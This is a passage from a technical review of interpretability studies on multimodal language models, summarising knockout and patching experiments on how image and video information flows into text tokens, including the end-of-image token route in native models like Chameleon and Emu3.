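Every column uses the same model and method, so this comparison is the best evidence that the critical depth changes with the task. For GQA, the question tokens have to attend to the image in the first half of the network, especially the first quarter. For grounding, the first quarter hardly matters, but each of the other three quarters is essential.

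The transfer doesn't happen at the same depth for all question-answering tasks either. Huang and colleagues stress the early layers, but performance on MMBench dropped most when attention was blocked in layers 8 to 15.

Blocking attention from the last position to the image (image→last) never lowered the GQA score by more than 0.6 points. This is consistent with the text-mediated route, although each block left 24 other layers where information could still have crossed. For grounding, the same block in layers 8 to 15 almost eliminated correct answers. In this task, the question tokens and the last position both seem to need access to the image, the first to find the object and the second to get its coordinates.

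Blocking attention among the image tokens in those layers was almost as harmful, reducing the RefCOCO score to 2.6%. Huang and colleagues argue that the model can't locate an object in the picture unless the image tokens exchange information to build a shared frame of reference.

Two of the grounding results are harder to explain. Blocking the question tokens from reading the image in the last eight layers lowered the score by 43 points, even though few layers remained in which to pass anything on. Blocking the last position from reading the image in layers 16 to 23 raised the score by about six points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the late layers turn visual information into more abstract meaning, which disturbs the exact positions, but they didn't test this separately.

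### Recognising a face and recalling a fact

Some questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?", require the model to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about them. Cohen and colleagues built a dataset, PopVQA, to separate these steps. It contains 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject.

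They first asked each model to name the subject, and kept only those it recognised. Then they asked the factual questions twice, once with the name in the text and once with only the picture:

| Model | Subjects recognised | Correct with name | Correct with picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
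| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

The models had recognised every subject in the comparison and often had the fact stored, so the difficulty lies in combining recognition with recall. Cohen and colleagues propose that recognition uses so many layers that too few remain for recall.

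One experiment replaced the image tokens' vectors at a single layer with vectors from a picture of another person. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model named the person from the inserted vectors when the patch was applied before about layer 20 of 32. After that, it abruptly switched to naming the original person, because the information needed to identify them had already reached the text tokens. Attention knockout gave nearly the same result. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the image tokens throughout the upper half of the network made recognition impossible, while blocking it only in the last third had minimal effect.

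This is good evidence that recognition finishes late, but weaker evidence that the delay causes the gap. The switch came at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and at layer 24 with CLIP. The CLIP version therefore had far fewer layers left for recall. If the delay caused the gap, the CLIP version should have had the larger gap, but its gap was slightly smaller. The comparison is rough because the two versions recognised different subjects.

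One common mistake does support Cohen and colleagues. When asked for a person's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture. They had recognized the person but apparently had not gone on to recall the relative. A direct test would be to give the model extra layers after recognition, for example by copying late vectors at the question tokens back into an earlier layer, and see whether the gap closes.

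### How video reaches the answer

A video adds another step, because the answer may depend on how one frame differs from the next. Kim, Kim and Han gave their models eight frames in order, and later frames can attend to earlier ones.

Blocking this exchange did nearly all its damage in the lower half of the model, but how much depended on the task. The figures are changes in accuracy:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Lower half blocked | Upper half blocked |
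|---|---|---|---|
| Action antonym | Whether someone puts on or takes off a jacket | −24.1% | −0.5% |
| Action sequence | What a person did first | −20.2% | −0.7% |
| Scene transition | In which order two scenes appear | −18.0% | −0.8% |
| Moving direction | Which way an object moves | −44.8% | −1.7% |
| Object count | How many objects are moving at the start | −60.8% | −1.2% |

In some errors, the model reversed the event exactly, describing a person who stood up as sitting down, or a sphere that moved right as moving left. It could still recognise what was in the frames but lost their order, so the drop doesn't look like a general breakdown.

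The critical layers for the three kinds of edge follow one another but overlap considerably. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information moves between frames in layers 6 to 15, from the video to the question tokens in layers 6 to 20, and from the question to the last position in layers 16 to 25. The probability of the correct option at the last position starts to rise around layer 20.

In other models, the stages come in the same order but at different depths. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, which has 28 layers, frames exchange information in the first five layers. Blocking that exchange in those layers cut the answer's probability by 65% on average. The last position doesn't depend much on the question until layer 21.

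The question tokens seem to attend to the right moment in the video only after information has passed between frames. In one example, the word "begins" attended to an object at the start of the video and "ends" to objects at the end. When attention between frames was blocked, both words attended to whatever was nearest in the sequence. This example shows only attention weights, but it is consistent with the accuracy results.

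The edges in the critical layers are the 42% that were enough for the 7-billion-parameter model when Kim, Kim and Han suppressed the other 58%, including video→last in every layer. That result comes from TVBench, the source of the five tasks. They had chosen the layers using one of those tasks, so the results on other benchmarks are more informative:

| Model and benchmark | All edges | Critical edges only |
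|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, TOMATO | 30.2 | 29.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, TOMATO | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, TOMATO | 32.2 | 31.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, TOMATO | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, LongVideoBench | 46.1 | 45.5 |

The models can therefore answer these questions without the last position attending directly to the video, but this depends on the prompt. When Kim, Kim and Han removed the answer options and had the model complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the", the last position attended directly to the video in the middle layers. The answer still emerged from around layer 20, so the format changed how the video information reached the last position more than it changed when the answer emerged.

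### Do frames need to read each other?

Gou and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the exchange between frames. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models with three kinds of knockout, which blocked attention from text tokens to video tokens, between video tokens in different frames, or between video tokens in the same frame. Blocking text-to-video attention in every layer greatly lowered performance, but blocking either kind of attention among video tokens in every layer had little effect.

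The benchmarks probably explain much of the disagreement. Without access to the video, the models in Gou and colleagues' tests reached 48% to 70% of their normal scores, so they could answer many questions from the text alone or by guessing. TVBench was designed to exclude questions that a model can solve from a single frame. Kim, Kim and Han also tried Video-MME, one of the benchmarks Gou and colleagues used. There, cutting the frames off from each other clearly hurt action recognition but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial perception.

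Filtering also widens the difference, since Kim, Kim and Han started from 100% accuracy and Gou and colleagues from around 60%. Text tokens may also be able to compare separate frames themselves when the question is simple enough.

The two studies agree more closely on the depth at which text tokens stop using information from the video. Gou and colleagues found that blocking attention from text tokens to video tokens beyond 60% depth made little or no difference on any benchmark. They therefore discarded all video tokens after layer 18 of 28, which reduced attention computation to about 64% of the original and lowered LLaVA-Video's score on Video-MME from 62.4% to 62.0%. When they also let video tokens attend only to other video tokens in the same frame in the first eight layers, computation fell to 37% of the original and the score to 60.0%.

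With four-layer windows, they found that a few stretches, such as layers 12 to 16, mattered far more than the rest.

*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied video models by replacing image tokens instead of blocking attention. In one version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on video, replacing the tokens that showed the relevant object with an average image vector reduced accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it only to 89.3%. Putting the vector for the object's written name in the same positions brought accuracy back up to 82.9%. The relevant information therefore enters the language model at the object's own location, and the vector for the object's name can replace much of it.

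*CircuitProbe* applies the logit lens to these tokens and finds that objects and actions become readable as words mainly in the middle to late layers. Kim, Kim and Han counted matching words across all video tokens and found words for objects in very early layers and words for actions from the middle layers on. *CircuitProbe* may find object words later because it uses a stricter measure, which requires the object's own tokens to translate into its name.

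Neither result shows at which layers the transfer to the text happens. Neo and colleagues found that the logit lens most often decoded the object tokens they studied in LLaVA-1.5 into the object's name at about 80% of the model's depth. According to most of the knockout results, the transfer to the text is complete by then. The model must therefore be able to use visual information well before the logit lens can decode it into a word.

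### Reading the video at the answer options

When a video question lists possible answers, information from the video seems to combine with the text mainly at the answer options. Kim, Kim and Han found that most of the information reaching the last position came from the correct option. For actions and scene changes, information reached that option mainly from the video directly. For moving objects, information about the object reached other words in the question first, and then the option.

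Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested this with 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair was correct and the other differed in a single detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B and blocked attention to the video from one part of the prompt at a time. Visual information entered the text mainly at the two candidate sentences. Nouns in these sentences were important throughout, and verbs mattered more when the question concerned the order of events.

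The study's layer-by-layer graphs don't show where the transfer happens. Testa and colleagues blocked attention in all layers at once and then used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the correct sentence. The graphs therefore show the layer at which a preference becomes readable under a complete block. Finding the layers where information passes from the video to the options would require blocking a few layers at a time.

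The results on the order of events call for extra caution. When the models chose between the letters A and B, they got 77% and 73% of these pairs right. The knockout analysis instead compared the probabilities of the full sentences, and by that measure the models scored 43% and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Testa and colleagues suspect that the models assign higher probabilities to some time expressions than to others, whatever the video shows.

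## Whether training decides where the image enters the text

Nearly all the results so far come from adapter-type models, whose language model was trained on text before it received any images. This training order might explain the routes that image information takes into the text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compared these models with native multimodal models and found a different route in the native ones, where much of the visual information reaches the text through a single token directly after the image.

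### The end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues define a native multimodal model as one that learns from images and text together from the start and can generate both. Such a model uses neither a pretrained language model nor an image encoder trained to match pictures with text. They tested Chameleon, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and Emu3, with 8 billion. Both models turn a picture into discrete codes with a VQ-GAN, a network that compresses images. These codes describe local features, whereas the vectors from an encoder such as CLIP already reflect what the picture shows.

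The four comparison models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U-7B, all started from a pretrained language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral generate only text, while Janus and VILA-U can also generate images.

In all these models, a special end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows. The causal mask lets this token attend to the whole image but not to the question, so its representation is the same whatever the user asks.

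Serra and colleagues gave the models 10,000 pictures from 100 animal classes, each followed by "This animal is a". In layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B, 40% to 50% of the attention from the text to the image part of the prompt went to the end-of-image token. To test whether the token's vector also identified the animal, they took the 30 most similar vectors from other pictures and counted how many came from the same class. The share rose above 40% in Chameleon-7B and above 25% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision it fell from about 20% to below 10%, while the share for ordinary image tokens stayed above 40%.

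### Blocking one token or the whole image

The researchers then ran two knockouts. In one, all the text after the image could attend to the image tokens but not to the end-of-image token. In the other, the text could attend to the end-of-image token but not to the image tokens.

| Model | Edges blocked | VQAv2 | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
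| | end-of-image→text | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image→text | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image→text | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | image→text | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image→text | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | image→text | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The VQAv2 column measures agreement with human answers, and the caption columns measure agreement with human captions. The ImageNet column reports the same-class measure for the model's output.

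Without the end-of-image token, Chameleon-7B loses half its VQAv2 score and about nine tenths of its caption scores, and Chameleon-34B's score on COCO captions falls from 0.47 to 0.01. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U do almost as well without the token as with it. LLaVA-OneVision fails completely without the image tokens.

Emu3 fits the pattern less well. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the token cuts its performance by roughly half across tasks, and that blocking the image tokens does less harm. Both statements hold for captions but not for VQAv2, where blocking the token lowers the score only from 0.57 to 0.48 and blocking the image tokens lowers it to 0.42. The token may hold the gist of a picture without the detail needed to answer a particular question, much like the prompt tokens in Kaduri and colleagues' experiments.

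VQAv2 is also a poor test of whether the token alone is enough. With the image tokens blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U scored 0.37 and 0.39 on it, although their captions scored 0.02 or less. Those answers were probably guesses, and Chameleon's 0.40 may be little better than guessing. The captions are better evidence, because Chameleon kept more than half its COCO score and Emu3 kept 86%. LLaVA-OneVision's 0.00 on VQAv2 is worse than guessing should produce, so the block probably disrupted the model as well as hiding the picture.

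A control in the appendix helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of disturbing attention. In the middle and final layers of Chameleon-7B, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the text's attention to the image, but its vector held almost no information about the animal. Blocking that token alone lowered the VQAv2 score to 0.42 and the COCO score to 0.32, close to the 0.40 and 0.27 from blocking every image token. Much of the drop in scores from blocking every image token may therefore come from redistributing attention weights.

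The same control makes the end-of-image result more credible. Blocking the end-of-image token did far more harm than blocking the last image token, even though the last image token received more attention through much of the network.

These experiments don't settle whether the last position reads the end-of-image token directly or gets that token's contents through the question tokens, because both knockouts treat all the text after the image as one group.

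### Changing the animal

Causal patching gives better evidence that the native models use the end-of-image token in a normal run. Serra and colleagues chose ten pairs of animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, with 100 pictures of each animal. They ran the model on a picture of one animal and, at a single layer, replaced the token's vector with the one from a picture of the other animal.

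At the most effective layers, the second animal became more probable than the first in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

The researchers also compared the model's probabilities for all words with those from a normal run on the second picture:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of word $i$ in the patched run and $p_i$ is its probability in the normal run on the second picture. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, so the patch reproduced most of the normal output for the second picture.

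The effect rose sharply only after about 30% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the token probably hasn't yet received everything it will get from the image, so information about the original animal can still reach it after the patch.

However, the experiment covers only animal naming, which requires the gist of a picture. Emu3's weaker result on VQAv2 leaves open whether finer details take the same path.

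### Training the dependence away

The native models don't have to work this way. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half from VQAv2 and half from a set of instructions about images, while preventing the models from attending to the end-of-image token. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models with every token visible.

Masking the token during training almost removed the models' dependence on it. When the researchers blocked the token afterwards, performance on COCO captions and VQAv2 stayed close to normal, whereas blocking it after ordinary fine-tuning still caused a large drop. Performance with the token unblocked stayed roughly constant in both cases.

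The training was short. One pass through the data takes about 117 updates of 128 examples each, and the method adjusts only a small set of added weights. The image tokens must therefore have held usable information already, or the models must have learned very quickly to keep it there. Either way, the architecture permits another route. The models' original training led to the single-token route, and a little more training can change it, which qualifies Serra and colleagues' description of that route as a structural consequence of how the models were built.

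### Three causes that the comparison can't separate

Serra and colleagues propose that three features of native models jointly produce the single-token route:

- **Generating images.** A model that has to predict both kinds of token may keep their vectors apart, leaving a narrow connection between them.
- **Training from scratch.** A pretrained language model already has a way of representing meaning, and adaptation can fit images into it. A model without that history may develop separate representations for images and text.
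- **Low-level image tokens.** Codes for local features are further from words than CLIP-like vectors are, so the model may need a place to assemble them into something more abstract.

Their measurements show that image and text vectors are widely separated in the native models. In Chameleon, the cosine similarity between them stays below 0.10 throughout the network. In Emu3 it falls from 0.2 to about zero, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The separation occurs alongside the single-token route, but this doesn't show what causes the route.

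| Model | Generates images | Trained from scratch | Source of image tokens | Depends on the end-of-image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | VQ-GAN | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | VQ-GAN | Yes, less on VQAv2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | No | SigLIP, similar to CLIP | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | Its own vision encoder | No |
| Janus | Yes | No | SigLIP for understanding | No |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | Discrete codes with text-aligned features | No |

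Janus and VILA-U show that generating images isn't enough to produce the route. VILA-U is the better counterexample, because Janus uses separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Training from scratch and low-level tokens always occur together in this comparison, so either could be responsible, or the route might require both. Image generation could still be necessary, since both native designs generate images.

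The sample of native models is also small. For Emu3, Serra and colleagues started from the version specialised in generating images, rather than the one its developers had tuned for understanding, and fine-tuned it on roughly 200,000 examples so that it could do both. Emu3's partial dependence on the token might reflect that training.

Three more models would separate the causes. The first would be a pretrained language model that takes VQ-GAN codes as input. The second would be trained from scratch on CLIP-like vectors, and the third would be trained from scratch on VQ-GAN codes but only to predict text. Running the same knockouts and patches on all three would show which feature matters.

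### Newer native models

The word "native" has since come to be used more broadly, which makes newer models harder to place in this comparison. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) includes some models with separate encoders that feed a joint network. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) lists 21 "native unified" models that both understand and generate images, but several, including Bagel, Show-o2 and Janus-Pro, build on pretrained language models and would count as non-native under Serra and colleagues' definition.

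Other researchers use the word for models without a separate image encoder. *PACE* (2026) tested how well such models perform after discarding image tokens partway through the network. With a quarter of the tokens left, Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, lost 11.9% of its score on MMBench and 43.7% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures. The encoder-free SAIL-7B lost 2.6% and 11.2%.

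This would be expected if a few tokens had already collected the important information. But it would also happen if encoder-free models had more redundant image tokens, which is *PACE*'s explanation. The method keeps the image tokens it ranks highest, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text could do without image tokens altogether. The study's own 2-billion-parameter model is also built on a Qwen3 language model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training from scratch.

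Training without an encoder doesn't necessarily reduce attention to the image tokens. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared models with 8 billion parameters at two points in training. Between those points, attention to image tokens at layer 12 of the encoder-free model rose from 0.217 to 0.645, approaching the level in the model with an encoder. This weakens the case that low-level input is a sufficient cause, although attention weight doesn't prove that the model uses the image tokens.

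The route from image to text may also depend on the kind of information a model has learned to extract. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), encoder-free models had global information about images after training on one billion tokens, but information about layout started near zero and grew with further training. A single summary token would suit global information better than layout, so the route might change during training. Knockouts at several stages of training could test this.

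*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) comes closer to a design that could separate the causes. It varies whether the vision component is pretrained, how much capacity the model reserves for vision, and where that capacity sits. It also repeats the comparison with a pretrained language model. It finds that dedicated capacity matters more for performance than pretraining the encoder. Applying Serra and colleagues' interventions to such a set of models would show whether the same choices also determine the route from image to text.

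### What adapter-type models inherit

Adapter-type models have broadly similar histories, but they differ in their language models, encoders and training data. Some of their behaviour seems to come from the language model. Kim and colleagues found that the attention heads important for naming an object were distributed similarly in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which use the same language model. They suggest that the language model partly determines the heads' roles before any training on images. But the two families also share an image encoder and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect.

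Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They gave a model either a picture or a caption and compared the resulting vectors at the last position. Training on instructions about images made the two vectors more alike in the middle layers, where the language model already represented the meaning of text.

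They then repeated this training while updating only some layers of the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training layers 6 to 16 gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, and training all the other layers gave 93.7%. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and the others gave 98.0%. Training the middle layers is thus enough to adapt the model, but the high scores from training the other layers show that it can also adapt there.

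The depth also varies between models. Palacios and colleagues skipped the processing of image tokens in windows of five layers and blocked the text tokens from attending to them there. This did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the image tokens also need processing before the text tokens attend to them. Blocking only image→text in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping the image tokens' own processing in those layers did a lot of harm. In LLaVA-1.5, both interventions did damage at about the same depth. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) attributes the late use of images in adapter-type models to their input, in which image tokens carry much more meaning than text tokens, so the early layers mainly build up the context of the text. If so, the encoder affects when image information reaches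 the text, even in models with the same general design.

### Size and family

LLaVA-1.5 allows the simplest comparison of model sizes, because both versions use Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues' knockouts and Kim and colleagues' tests of the template tokens both suggest that in the larger version, the question tokens receive more of the information needed for the answer.

Larger models also have more redundant heads, which may be why Kim and colleagues' linear model of head contributions predicted the larger models' scores less well. But this redundancy need not change the route. Salazar and colleagues found that each task's preferred route was the same in Qwen3-VL models from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

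Differences between families are larger. Salazar and colleagues' appendix gives knockout results for three models, and the scores without any image show how much visual information survives. Each cell below gives accuracy in a normal run, with image→question blocked in every layer, and without the image:

| Task and pictures | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 100 / 100 / 24.5 | 100 / 100 / 26.5 | 100 / 24.5 / 24.5 |
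| Localization, shapes | 100 / 100 / 24.0 | 100 / 100 / 23.0 | 75.8 / 26.3 / 27.5 |
| Relations, Controlled CLEVR | 94.6 / 53.4 / 25.0 | 81.6 / 63.0 / 25.0 | 67.4 / 25.0 / 25.0 |
| Relations, COCO | 76.8 / 49.3 / 36.6 | 73.9 / 50.5 / 36.1 | 55.2 / 29.1 / 30.7 |
| Localization, COCO | 55.6 / 38.6 / 25.2 | 51.9 / 36.9 / 26.0 | 46.4 / 25.3 / 25.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image has almost the same effect as removing the image. On all ten datasets in the appendix, the model's score is then within about four points of its score without an image. In the other two models, the last position and the template tokens can usually still get part of the answer from the image.

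LLaVA-1.5 also depends more than the newer models on the next step, question→last. Blocking it lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO relations by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5 lost 3.4 points and Qwen3-VL gained 0.7. The newer models may pass more information through template tokens, which this knockout does not block.

The difference may come from how much masking disrupts each model as much as from the routes the models normally use, since LLaVA-1.5 performed far better when Kim and colleagues used averaged vectors instead of a mask. Much of the dispute over the direct and text-mediated routes is based on masking experiments in LLaVA-1.5, the model whose performance suffers most when image→question is blocked.
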